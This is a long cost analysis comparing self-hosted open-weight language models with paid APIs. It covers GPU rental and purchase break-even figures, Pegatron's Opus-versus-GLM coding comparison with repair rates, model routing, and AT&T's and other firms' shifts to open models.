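Whether four B200s can match the prices in the table depends on how well the firm runs them. Lambda, another company that rents out processors, measured 7,270 tokens a second for GLM-5.2 on eight B200s, counting prompts and replies, with 32 requests at a time. Half of that is about 3,600, enough to match Zhipu's price but not DeepInfra's. *Running GLM-5 on B200*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a much higher rate for an earlier model in the same family. The best set-up handled 2,792 tokens a second on each processor while writing 50 tokens a second for each user. Four processors at that rate would handle about 11,200 and could match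 any price in the table. Both tests used more input per output token than the example does, which raises the totals because models process input faster than they generate output.

A firm will find it harder to generate enough requests than to get a machine that can handle them. The 600 employees in the earlier example, each sending 50 requests a day, would make 600,000 requests in 20 working days. To reach 5.4 billion tokens, each request would have to use about 9,000. If all the work arrived in office hours, the machine would have to handle 9,300 tokens a second, far above half of Lambda's figure. Renting the processors only for those hours would reduce the firm's bill, but the machine would still have to average 2,070 tokens a second while it was on.

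Hosts also discount delayed processing, which reduces the benefit of saving work for the night. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* page lists the next version of the model at $1.40 and $4.40 for immediate replies, and at half that for work returned within 24 hours. At half price, the four B200s would need to process 10.7 billion tokens a month to break even. API customers also get this newer version at the price Zhipu charges for GLM-5.2.

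Prompt caching would lower the API bill and so raise the break-even volume, but it would also let the firm's own machine handle more tokens. SemiAnalysis measured 6,939 tokens a second per B200 GPU with GLM-5.3 on excerpts from recorded agent sessions, where most of the input repeats.

### Why hosts can charge so little

A host keeps its processors busy by pooling many customers' requests, as DeepSeek did. It may also pay less for its processors. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B200 costs a large cloud company that owns it $1.73 an hour, less than half of GMI Cloud's rental price.

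These advantages leave room for profit even at the lowest prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that a million tokens cost a smaller cloud company specialising in AI $0.21 at the tested speed, with eight input tokens for each output token. DeepInfra's reduced price for the same mix averages $0.70. At that price, a host with those costs could pay for its processors by using less than a third of their capacity, though it would still have to pay its staff.

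Competition pushes hosts to pass some of their savings on to customers. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. The study also found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores.

Prices for the same model still vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 16 hosts. Most match Zhipu's price, but the highest average price is 25 times the lowest. The cheapest host, Multiverse Computing, charges $0.17 for input and $0.54 for output, but it runs the model through its own compression system. DeepInfra, a competitor, advises buyers to test the output quality first.

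MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) finds that prices for the same older model can vary tenfold between hosts, and suggests several reasons. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and how long a prompt they accept, and some may run a quantized version without saying so. A company may also stay with an expensive cloud platform because it already has a contract there. MIRI argues that competition should push the lowest price towards the cost of running the model, but warns that some hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers. If so, their prices could rise. DeepInfra gives no end date for its discount, so a firm can protect itself by budgeting at the list price.

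### Processor prices in 2026

By late 2026, the $4.00 an hour in the example looked low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of a B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week. The older H100 and H200 also became more expensive that week, while the newer B300 fell to $10.85. An implied price is not a seller's quote, so it does not prove that rents have doubled since the summer, but a firm should not count on getting $4.00.

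The big cloud platforms charge even more. *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026), a cost study by Lenovo, which sells servers, lists Amazon's December 2025 price for eight B200s as $113.93 an hour, or $14.24 per processor. The table shows how much the hourly price of a processor changes the cost comparison between running GLM-5.2 on four B200s and buying access to it from Zhipu.

| Price of a B200 | Per hour | Break-even volume per month | Average tokens per second |
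|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a large cloud company that owns it | $1.73 | 2.3 billion | 890 |
| GMI Cloud, summer 2026 | $4.00 | 5.4 billion | 2,070 |
| Implied rental price, November 2026 | $9.52 | 12.8 billion | 4,920 |
| Amazon, without a long contract | $14.24 | 19.1 billion | 7,360 |

At the November price, a firm would have to run the model more than a third faster than the speed Lambda measured, 24 hours a day, just to match the cost of using a host that charges nearly twice DeepInfra's list price.

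Older processors are cheaper to rent, and firms can negotiate a lower price than the one advertised. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers of specialist AI clouds were paying an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Patil's tests used Microsoft's list price of $6.98.

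A firm that buys its hardware is not exposed to changes in rental prices. In January 2026, Lenovo usually sold a server with eight H200s for about $278,000, one with eight B200s for $338,000 and one with eight B300s for $462,000. The B200 server would become cheaper than renting after about 22 months of continuous use at GMI Cloud's price, or after seven months at the November rental price if the server still sold for its January price. Both estimates include maintenance, power, cooling and data-centre space, and use Lenovo's power cost for the B300 server.

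### What hardware sellers claim

Lenovo claims that a firm that buys a server instead of renting one can recover the cost in under four months. It also claims that the firm can then produce tokens up to 18 times more cheaply than it could buy them.

Lenovo gets its four-month figure by dividing the $250,142 price of a server with eight H100s by the hourly saving from running it instead of renting from Microsoft at $98.32 an hour. This gives 2,720 hours of continuous use, or 3.7 months. But Lenovo notes that it no longer sells this server, and Amazon's rate for eight H100s was only $55.04 an hour. At the $2.74 per processor per hour that customers of specialist clouds were paying in October, the same calculation gives about 16,100 hours, or 22 months.

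The study presents four months as a great improvement on the 12 to 18 months of earlier hardware. Most of the change in this example comes from how Lenovo priced its own server. The 2025 edition of Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* used the same Microsoft-level rate of $98.32 and a server with the same generation of processors, and got 11.9 months. That edition priced the server at $833,806, without a discount, whereas the new one uses the price customers usually pay. Putting the old price into the new calculation gives 12.6 months.

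Lenovo calculates that running the model yourself is 18 times cheaper by dividing the hourly cost of the H100 server by its speed in an industry benchmark, 30,576 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That gives $0.11 per million output tokens, compared with about $2.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To reach that cost, the server would have to run at benchmark speed day and night for five years. Lenovo also compares an open model with a closed one. In early 2025, MIRI found a host selling a similar Llama model at an average of $0.20 per million tokens, around a tenth of the GPT-5 mini price. A fully loaded server might still be cheaper than that host, but by much less than 18 times.

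Lenovo leaves staff costs out of both editions of its study. In the 2025 edition, it said a later update would include staffing and software, but the 2026 edition adds only maintenance and data-centre space.

Other sellers also advertise savings, but not all of their figures are independent evidence. Monterail, a software company, traced the savings advertised by the AI company Cohere and the supplier Fortuna Data to Lenovo's analysis. Dell's separate estimate of savings of up to 63% appears in *5 key reasons on-premises generative AI outperforms the public cloud*, an ITPro article that Dell sponsored. That estimate also compares owning hardware with using the public cloud, so a firm can't use it to judge whether owning hardware would be cheaper than paying a host by the token.

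### When owning still wins

**Running the model yourself can be cheaper at steady, high volume.** Owning the B200 server costs about $18.65 an hour if it lasts five years, including the running costs above. The table shows the average number of tokens per second needed to match the price of hosted GLM-5.2, and that rate as a share of the 7,270 tokens per second Lambda measured on eight B200s.

| Costs included | Per hour | To match Zhipu's price | To match DeepInfra's list price |
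|---|---|---|---|
| Server lasting five years, no staff | $18.65 | 2,410 (33%) | 4,460 (61%) |
| The same with a half-time engineer | $29.22 | 3,780 (52%) | 6,980 (96%) |
| Server lasting three years, with a half-time engineer | $34.37 | 4,440 (61%) | 8,210 (113%) |

A firm with one server and ordinary software would struggle to match DeepInfra's price once it paid an engineer. With enough simultaneous requests and skilled tuning, it could come closer to the speeds SemiAnalysis reports, about 22,300 tokens a second for eight processors. At that speed, even the last row would require only 37% of capacity, though that is still 21 billion tokens a month. Firms with that much regular work are the strongest candidates for running large models themselves, and they can spread the engineer's wages over several servers.

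Buying hardware for a small model is safe mainly because a suitable card costs only $2,000, so a firm loses little if demand falls short. Knoop and Holtmann's figures for Qwen3-8B, with short prompts and 128 requests at once, imply that one RTX 5090 could generate about 4.4 billion tokens in a month of working hours. The budget APIs in their comparison charge at least $0.19 per million tokens, so the same output would cost at least $830 and the card would pay for itself in under three months. However, MIRI found models of this size on sale for $0.03 per million in early 2025. At that price, the card would take about 17 months to pay for itself at full load, and some 14 years at a tenth of that load.

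Running a model locally can be cheaper when a firm already owns idle processors, because their purchase price no longer affects the decision. The sixteen A100s that would take 154 months to pay for themselves against hosted GLM-5.2 use only $169 of electricity a month and would replace a monthly bill of $1,723. If existing staff can maintain them, the firm saves money from the first month. Pan and colleagues point out that large companies often have such processors for other work. The saving disappears if the firm could earn more by selling or renting out the processors than it saves by using them, or if it soon needs them for something else.

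The price of electricity rarely determines whether running a new data-centre server is cheaper than paying by the token. In Lenovo's calculations, power and cooling make up just under a fifth of the five-year cost of the H200 and B300 servers, so halving the price of electricity would cut the total by less than 10%. The price matters more for gaming cards, where electricity can be more than a quarter of the combined cost of card and power. It matters most for processors the firm has already paid for, where electricity may be the only large cost left.

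## What happened when one company did the same work both ways?

Break-even calculations usually assume that the local model does the same work as the closed model it replaces. Peng and colleagues compared the two on real work at Pegatron, whose GLM server was described earlier. For 28 days from 11 May 2026, one developer built software with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, paid for by the token. For the next 28 days, the same developer worked on the same software with Zhipu's GLM models, which ran in 4-bit form on Pegatron's own processors. Counting only a share of the machine's cost, the GLM models cost less than a third as much as Claude, but three-quarters of the changes made with them were repairs.

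The software was an internal platform for AI applications, already in use and written mostly in Python and TypeScript. In both periods the developer worked through a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests in a loop. Opus ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, and GLM ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models. Each supplier released a better model partway through, so Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 replaced GLM-5.1. Every change had to pass the same automated checks and human review.

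### The two bills

The table shows what Pegatron's developer used and paid for with Opus.

| | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 15,202 | $0.50 | $7,601 |
| Input written to the cache | 108 | $6.25 | $675 |
| Other input | 1 | $5.00 | $5 |
| Output | 20 | $25.00 | $504 |
| Total | 15,331 | $0.57 on average | $8,785 |

Claude Code resends the whole session at every step, about 480,000 tokens each time. Because 99.3% of the input came from the cache, the bill was 88.6% lower than the $77,059 that the same tokens would have cost at full price.

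For the local model, Peng and colleagues used a rental price of $16 an hour for four B200 processors. Reserving them around the clock for 28 days would cost $10,752. Pegatron's internal billing charges a developer for 160 hours, a normal working month, or $2,560. GLM processed 906 million tokens, so it cost $11.87 per million tokens on reserved processors and $2.83 on shared ones. Opus was far cheaper per token than either, but its total bill was more than three times the $2,560 charge for shared use because it used 16.9 times as many tokens.

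The developer produced similar amounts of code in both periods, about 76,000 new lines with Opus and 80,000 with GLM, so the extra tokens did not go into extra code. Claude Code made 2.6 times as many requests, and each was about 6.5 times as long, although the two systems count requests differently.

The agent program may explain part of this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three agent programs on the same programming problems. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of Pegatron's model, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, partly because it sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while OpenCode sends 7,000. But with Opus 5.5, the most expensive program cost only 8% more than the cheapest. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that a lighter program called Pi succeeded about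 as often as Claude Code, at a fifth to a thirtieth of the cost per success. Pegatron might therefore have cut its API bill by changing the agent program and keeping Opus, but nobody tested that combination on its code.

### How much caching changes a real bill

Small changes in the share of cached input can change the cost a lot. If 90% of Claude Code's input had come from the cache instead of 99.3%, and the rest had been charged at the cache-writing price, the bill would have been about $17,000, almost twice the actual amount.

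*Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that caching works only if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. A program that puts the current time near the top of each prompt can therefore lose the discount on everything after the time. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80%, less than Pegatron's, in tests of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks.

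The discount for cached input can also disappear for reasons the buyer does not control. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave several agents the same machine-learning task, using DeepSeek's V4-Flash through the host Ollama Cloud. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 with Pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The host served 97% to 98% of Pi's input from the cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. Claude Code would have cost about $0.20 if the host had cached as much of its input as Pi's. The same host cached Claude Code's input normally with V4.1-Flash. A firm therefore has to check the cache figures for its own combination of model, host and agent program.

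Pegatron's local server also read 86.4% of its input from cache. This didn't lower the bill, because the company paid by the hour, but it reduced the processors' work and the developer's waiting time. The time saved can be large on modest hardware. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), a report on several months of coding with small open models, recorded a median wait of 69 seconds before a reply began when nothing was cached, and under 3 seconds when almost everything was.

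### Three-quarters of the changes were repairs

Programmers save their work in commits, sets of changes that each have a short description. Peng and colleagues counted a commit as a repair if its description contained "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". By that rule, 45.9% of the commits made with Opus were repairs (113 of 246), compared with 74.9% of those made with GLM (275 of 367).

The table compares changes of similar size because large changes are less likely to be repairs, and they made up 35% of the commits with Opus but 23% with GLM. A change counts as large if it affects at least three parts of the software, at least five files or more than 200 lines.

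| Size of change | Repairs with Opus | Repairs with GLM | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 15.1% | 46.5% | 4.88 |
| Medium | 61.2% | 80.6% | 2.63 |
| Small | 63.4% | 86.9% | 3.81 |
| All, adjusted for size | | | 3.61 |

The odds of a repair are the number of repairs divided by the number of other commits. With Opus, 113 repairs and 133 other commits give odds of 0.85. With GLM, 275 repairs and 92 other commits give odds of 2.99, which is 3.52 times as high. Comparing only commits of similar size and combining the results raises the ratio slightly, to 3.61. Repairs' share of all commits was only 1.6 times as high with GLM as with Opus, so the odds ratio should not be read as how many times more common repairs were.

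Most of the added repairs corrected faulty logic. These rose from 61 with Opus to 196 with GLM, while repairs to the way code used other software rose from 3 to 29. In one case, GLM wrote code to connect to a service inside Pegatron's network, but the code picked up the wrong settings and sent its traffic through an outside proxy. The fault appeared only when the code ran. Repairs rose less in TypeScript, where automatic checks catch many mistakes before a commit, than in Python.

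The repairs also came in longer runs with GLM. Series of three or more consecutive repairs made up 70% of commits with GLM and 35% with Opus, and the longest series was 58 repairs with GLM and 18 with Opus. The developer did not get better at avoiding repairs, as their share was 78% in the first two weeks with GLM and 73% in the last two.

### Was the model to blame?

The developer, first author Peng, knew what the comparison was testing. Nobody assigned tasks to the models at random, and GLM was always used second, when the software was larger. The agent program, number format, serving system and tasks also changed along with the model.

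Some of the Opus repairs had little to do with the model, because the developer was building the automated test system at the time. Of the 113 repairs, 47 were to tests or that system. Leaving such repairs out of both periods widens the gap, with repair shares of 33% for Opus and 73% for GLM. But the Opus period also included twice as many commits for documentation and housekeeping, which lowered its repair share. Leaving out those commits instead, and counting only commits explicitly labelled as fixes as repairs, gives shares of 55% and 76%.

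Commit habits are harder to rule out. If OpenCode saved each small correction separately while Claude Code bundled several together, the repair share would rise even if the code were no worse. Peng and colleagues argue that the kinds of repair also changed, which bundling would not explain. However, that change was not statistically significant once they excluded work on tests.

The agent program probably does not account for the whole gap. Liu and Han tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 hard programming problems, with two attempts at each problem per program. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. But with one Qwen model, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two programs, so a poor match between program and model can substantially hurt performance.

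Pegatron did not run GLM without quantization, so it is unknown how much compressing it to 4 bits reduced its performance. GLM-5.2 was already weaker than Opus 4.8 before compression, scoring 62.1% to Opus's 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a public programming test.

The evidence indicates that Pegatron's local set-up needed more repairs than its API set-up. Labelling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, which appears at every size of change and in both programming languages. The exact ratio is much less reliable. The published 95% range for the unadjusted figure, 2.5 to 5.0, was calculated as if each commit were independent, but one person's consecutive commits are related.

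### Adding the cost of repairs

To compare total costs, Peng and colleagues charged 15 minutes of the developer's time for each repair, at $35 an hour, the full cost of employing a senior engineer in Taiwan. Repairs came to 28 hours with Opus and 69 with GLM. They used 15 minutes for both because the typical gap before a repair commit was similar, 14.1 minutes with Opus and 13.2 with GLM. They also added $893 to the local bill, mostly for power and cooling.

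| | Opus by API | GLM, shared processors | GLM, reserved processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or processors | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, space and support staff | none | $893 | $893 |
| Repair labour | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

On these assumptions, local deployment on shared processors cost 40.1% less than the API, while local deployment on reserved processors cost 43.8% more. The extra repairs used up $1,418 of a $5,332 saving on shared processors.

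Peng and colleagues then varied the wage from $27 to $45 an hour, the rent from $3 to $6 per processor and the repair time from 10 to 25 minutes. Shared processors saved 9% to 56% compared with the API, while reserved ones always cost more. A discount of about 45% on the API bill would have eliminated the saving from shared processors.

Wages outside Taiwan can be much higher than the range tested. At $89 an hour, the figure used earlier for the median cost of a US security analyst, the shared saving falls to 15%. If each repair also takes 25 minutes, local deployment costs 5% more than the API. The calculation leaves out the cost of delays in delivering software, which could matter more than the labour. The median time between commits in a working session rose from 6 to 13 minutes.

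Pegatron sells servers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that local deployment saves money, though not in the finding about repairs. It calls itself a "total server solution provider" in a press release about supplying racks of Nvidia processors to US data centres (Pegatron, 2025). Some of the accounting also overstates the cost of local deployment. For example, the rental price already covers power and space, but the authors add those costs again.

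### Who pays for the rest of the machine?

The $2,560 charge follows a billing convention that counts only 160 of the 672 hours, although GLM ran day and night, including when the developer was away. Pegatron recovers the full cost of four processors only if about four developers share them.

One machine could probably serve that many. GLM's 906 million tokens average about 370 a second, roughly a tenth of the rate Lambda's test implies for four B200s. The chipmaker AMD advertises a GLM-5.2 server for up to 50 users, 30 of them at once, though that is a seller's claim. Two developers with Peng's workload would have been enough to make a reserved machine cheaper than the API, because it is cheaper as long as each developer's share stays below about 405 hours.

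Few developers have that workload. Datasaur, an AI vendor, estimates that 40 developers working with agents use about 8.4 billion tokens a month, or 210 million each. Peng used 73 times that amount with Opus, although the two counts may treat cached tokens differently. A lighter user would have a smaller API bill, but a share of the machine would still cost $3,453 with power and support. *How many devs*, a guide from the Belgian research centre imec, puts average utilization at 15% to 22% for processors that serve a company's own developer tools. A firm whose machine is idle that much has to charge more per developer or absorb the loss.

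### Splitting the work between models

A firm could also send hard tasks to Opus and easy ones to GLM. To estimate what this would cost, Peng and colleagues took all 613 commits from both periods and applied each model's cost per commit and its repair rate for changes of that size. The totals include repair labour. They differ from those above because each option's total covers the same 613 commits.

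| Work sent to Opus | Total cost | Share of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $11,419 | 49.1% |
| Large and medium changes | $9,890 | 57.9% |
| Large changes only | $8,412 | 64.6% |
| None | $7,388 | 73.4% |

In the replay, moving work from Opus to GLM always saved money but added repairs, even when only small changes were moved. The replay is only a rough guide to how a real router would perform, because it sorts work by the size of the finished change, which a router would have to estimate in advance. It also uses the same processing cost for large and small changes.

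Jain tried another division of labour on small programming tasks, with Opus 5.5 planning the work and checking code written by a small local model. In one set of 15 trials, Opus working alone succeeded every time, at $0.14 per success in API charges. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the code, 12 to 14 trials succeeded, depending on the instructions, at $0.20 to $0.21 per success. On a separate set of tasks, Opus alone succeeded in all 45 trials at $0.15 per success, but when Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 wrote the code, only 12 succeeded, at $1.31 per success. Strict formatting rules caused some of those failures. Jain later ran 13 Nemotron programs that had been rejected only for renaming inputs, and 7 of them worked. Both local models are far smaller than GLM-5.2. Even without the cost of running them, which Jain did not count, explaining tasks to them and checking their work cost more in Opus tokens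 than having Opus write the code.

### The same work at later prices

Pegatron's 40% saving did not last. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached input for Opus 5.5 at $0.20 per million tokens, down from $0.50 for the models Pegatron used. Cached input made up most of Pegatron's bill, so the same tokens would now cost $3,988, 55% less than before. Processor rents have risen, to an implied $9.52 an hour for a B200 in late November.

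The table reprices the original work and adds an option Pegatron did not try, buying GLM-5.2 from Zhipu by the token. It assumes the same token counts and repairs as in the original work, though newer models might change both.

| Option | API or processors, with running costs | Repair labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus at the original prices | $8,785 | $989 | $9,774 |
| Opus at Opus 5.5 prices | $3,988 | $989 | $4,977 |
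| GLM on shared processors, $4.00 an hour | $3,453 | $2,406 | $5,859 |
| GLM on shared processors, $9.52 an hour | $6,986 | $2,406 | $9,392 |
| GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, no cache discount | $1,283 | $2,406 | $3,689 |

Even at the original rent, the shared processors now cost 18% more than Opus. In the replay, using Opus for all 613 commits would now cost $6,622, less than using GLM for all of them, so moving work to the local model would increase both costs and repairs.

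Hosted GLM-5.2 is the cheapest option in the table, and it would also have been the cheapest during the original comparison. Pegatron therefore saved money by switching to an open model, but lost some of that saving by running the model on its own processors. In return, its code never left its network. At the original prices, that privacy cost about $2,170 per developer every 28 days.

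## Which firms have moved work to open models, and how do they divide it?

Open models have improved since Pegatron's comparison ended in July, and firms with much larger AI bills than Pegatron's have moved work to them. Most of these firms keep a closed model for hard tasks and send routine ones to an open model. Few disclose whether the open model runs on their own machines or another company's.

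### What open models can do now

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that rates models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

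Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days of the gap have passed since then. By this measure, a firm that downloaded the model that day and kept it for a year would be 14 months behind at the end of that year.

Open models trail closed ones by more in some skills than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cybersecurity work, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Barry's employer, the research group Epoch AI, reports a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. In general ability, the gap averaged four months from January to May, roughly the difference Epoch AI measured between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

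These averages are a poor guide to choosing a model for a routine task, because the model only has to be good enough for that task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and concludes that either kind will do for tasks of less than eight hours. But these estimates are based on the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a firm that needs nearly every attempt to succeed would have to use the models only for much shorter tasks.

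Models with similar scores on a public test can also differ seriously at work, as Pegatron's repairs showed. A firm therefore has to test models on its own tasks before dividing those tasks between them.

### How a router divides the work

A router is software that chooses a model for each request. Before using one, a firm runs samples of its work through several models and records the cost and quality of each. When a request arrives, the router estimates what kind of task it is, rules out any model not allowed to receive the data, and picks the cheapest remaining model that should do the task well enough. If a check finds that the answer is wrong, the router sends the request to a stronger model.

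The cost of a failed attempt therefore includes both models:

**average cost per request = s × c + (1 − s + s × f) × e**

Here *s* is the share of requests sent first to the cheap model, *f* is the share of those that fail, and *c* and *e* are the costs of a request on the cheap and expensive models.

In *The Pulse*, Gergely reproduces Uber's figures for automated code review, which provide realistic costs. The most expensive open model costs Uber $0.30 per review, while closed models cost from $0.50 to $2.50. Suppose a firm has 1,000 reviews to do, sends 70% of them to the open model and finds that 10% of those fail.

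| Reviews | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent first to the open model | 700 | $0.30 | $210 |
| Failed and sent again to the closed model | 70 | $2.50 | $175 |
| Sent straight to the closed model | 300 | $2.50 | $750 |
| All | 1,000 | $1.14 on average | $1,135 |

Using the closed model for everything would cost $2,500, so the router saves 55%. With the $0.50 closed model, the same division costs $395 instead of $500 and saves only 21%. Trying the open model first saves money as long as fewer than 88% of its reviews fail with the more expensive closed model as the alternative, or 40% with the cheaper one.

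The calculation assumes that finding the failures is free. Automated tests can catch many faults in code, but somebody may have to read a summary to see that it is wrong. At $89 an hour, the wage used earlier for a US security analyst, one minute on each of the 700 open-model reviews would cost $1,038, or three-quarters of the larger saving.

The work that stays on the expensive model limits how much a firm can save, however cheap the other model is. Constantin (2026), in *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*, compared a price of $50 at Anthropic with 87 cents at DeepSeek for the same amount of text. Even at those prices, dividing the work as in the example would save only 62%. 智东西 reports that some executives who use routers claim savings of up to 95% on certain kinds of work. At the prices Constantin compared, a firm could save that much only if the cheap model handled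 about 97% of the work without a failure.

Changing models mid-task can cost more than it saves, because the new model has no cache of the conversation. Suppose a programming session has reached 400,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. Rereading them from the cache costs $0.08, whereas having GLM-5.2 read them for the first time costs $0.56 at Zhipu's price. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash could read them for $0.06 outside peak hours, so the router needs current prices as well as a measure of difficulty.

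### How AT&T divides its work

The American telecommunications company AT&T has increased its use of AI from about 8 billion tokens a day last year to 45 billion. Its chief data and AI officer writes in *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026) that only a small percentage of the company's tasks need the most advanced models. AT&T's router selects a model at every turn of a conversation, based on speed, cost, expected quality and what is in the cache.

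Mark Austin, a vice-president in AT&T's data office, says in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that his team ranks the company's uses of AI by tokens and cost. For each one, the team decides whether to improve the prompt, move the work to an open model, train a model further or use the router. Austin estimates that open models are six to ten months behind closed ones, so an open model should now be able to do any job that AT&T gave to a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps with a revised prompt. Those jobs account for about 25% of the company's tokens.

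The team also found seven uses that did not need a language model. Most of them sort items into a few fixed categories, which older machine-learning software can do without using tokens.

AT&T now uses open models for all its summarising and analysis of customer-service calls, according to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*. Its programmers still use leading closed models to write code, but can use open ones to summarise code colleagues have already submitted.

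Published figures for the share of AT&T's work on open models differ in what they count and in when the share is expected to grow. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* summarises an interview that Austin gave to The Information. Tan (2026) interviewed Markus for the *New York Times* article *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 based its article *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026) on a *Financial Times* report.

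| Source | Date in 2026 | Share on open models | What AT&T expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 12 August | About 25% of AI use | 70% to 80% "over time" |
| PYMNTS | 20 August | 40% of employees' queries | 60% to 70% in the coming years |
| Fierce Network | Summer | 25% to 40% of tokens this year | 65% to 70%, with no date |
| Tan | 7 September | 40% of AI use, up from 20% in May | Perhaps 60% in the coming months |
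| 机器之心 | 2 October | About 40% of AI work | 70% within a year |

The difference between the 25% and 40% figures, given eight days apart in August, probably reflects different measures rather than a real jump. Markus gave Dow Jones a figure for the whole company, while Austin was discussing employees' queries. A query may use a few hundred tokens or several million, so a share of queries can differ widely from a share of tokens.

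Most of AT&T's target dates are compatible, with 60% expected within months, 70% within a year and perhaps 80% later. Only the phrase "coming years" in PYMNTS' summary suggests a slower pace. The one-year target is more recent, but it is an executive's expectation, and AT&T could miss it.

Markus claims in an article that AT&T is reducing AI costs by "as much as 90%". Markus was more specific with Dow Jones, which reports savings of 80% to 90% "in certain applications". Austin said in an interview that the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks fell by up to 56% after AT&T began using routing tools from LiteLLM. Gergely describes this as a 56% cut in AT&T's AI bill, which is a broader claim than Austin's.

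Austin told Fierce Network that AT&T's costs had stayed relatively flat while its AI use rose more than fivefold. If so, the average cost per token has fallen by about 82%, close to the saving of "up to 80%" that Tan reports. Open models alone are unlikely to explain this drop, because if they handle 40% of the tokens at a tenth of the previous price, they reduce the average by only 36%.

Better use of the cache and cheaper closed models may account for some of the rest. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that cheaper closed models are also helping businesses contain their spending. Bratton and Holmes report in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives* that AT&T has also limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant.

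Quality fell by 2% on the tasks where costs fell by up to 56%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of fixing mistakes. If the 2% means one more failure in every 50 tasks, and each failure takes 15 minutes to fix at $89 an hour, the added labour averages about 45 cents a task. A 56% saving covers that only if model charges were previously more than about 80 cents a task, which is easily true of long programming sessions but not of short questions.

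AT&T uses Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. It has also trained Gemma further on telecommunications documents to make its own model, OTel, which helps find the causes of network faults. Dow Jones reports that Markus has experimented with Chinese models, while Tan reports that AT&T researches them but doesn't use them. These reports can both be true if the company tests the models without using them for real work.

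To build the latest version of OTel, AT&T rented about 530 processors from Microsoft, 430 of them made by AMD. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open model, processed more than 700 billion tokens a month on this service, mostly to prepare training data. Microsoft claims that using open models saved tens of millions of dollars compared with the most advanced "frontier" models. That comparison favors open models, since a firm preparing data on this scale could also have chosen a cheap closed model.

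AT&T has not disclosed where all its other open models run. Markus told Dow Jones that the company would probably use a mix of cloud services and its own hardware in the future. It has enough work to fill its own machines. Its open-model work, at 40 per cent of 45 billion tokens a day, comes to 540 billion a month. In the earlier GLM-5.2 example, a machine with four rented B200s had to process 13.2 billion tokens a month to match DeepInfra's reduced price. AT&T's work could bring about 40 such machines to that volume.

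### Firms that replaced one model with another

Lindy, a San Francisco startup whose software manages email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek-V4, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Anthropic had been its largest expense, exceeding the payroll for more than two dozen employees. Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, says the new model costs a tenth as much and has saved millions of dollars. He found it as good as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet at sorting inboxes, drafting emails and transcribing meetings, according to 智东西.

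Lindy switched before DeepSeek raised prices in September, so its saving will have shrunk if it was buying V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Lindy has not disclosed who runs the model.

Detail, which uses AI to find bugs in software, moved about 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to GLM and its own custom models. 智东西 does not report the firm's total saving or where the machines are located. Finding bugs is harder than sorting email, so the case suggests that open models can do some demanding technical work, though the only evidence is the founder's word.

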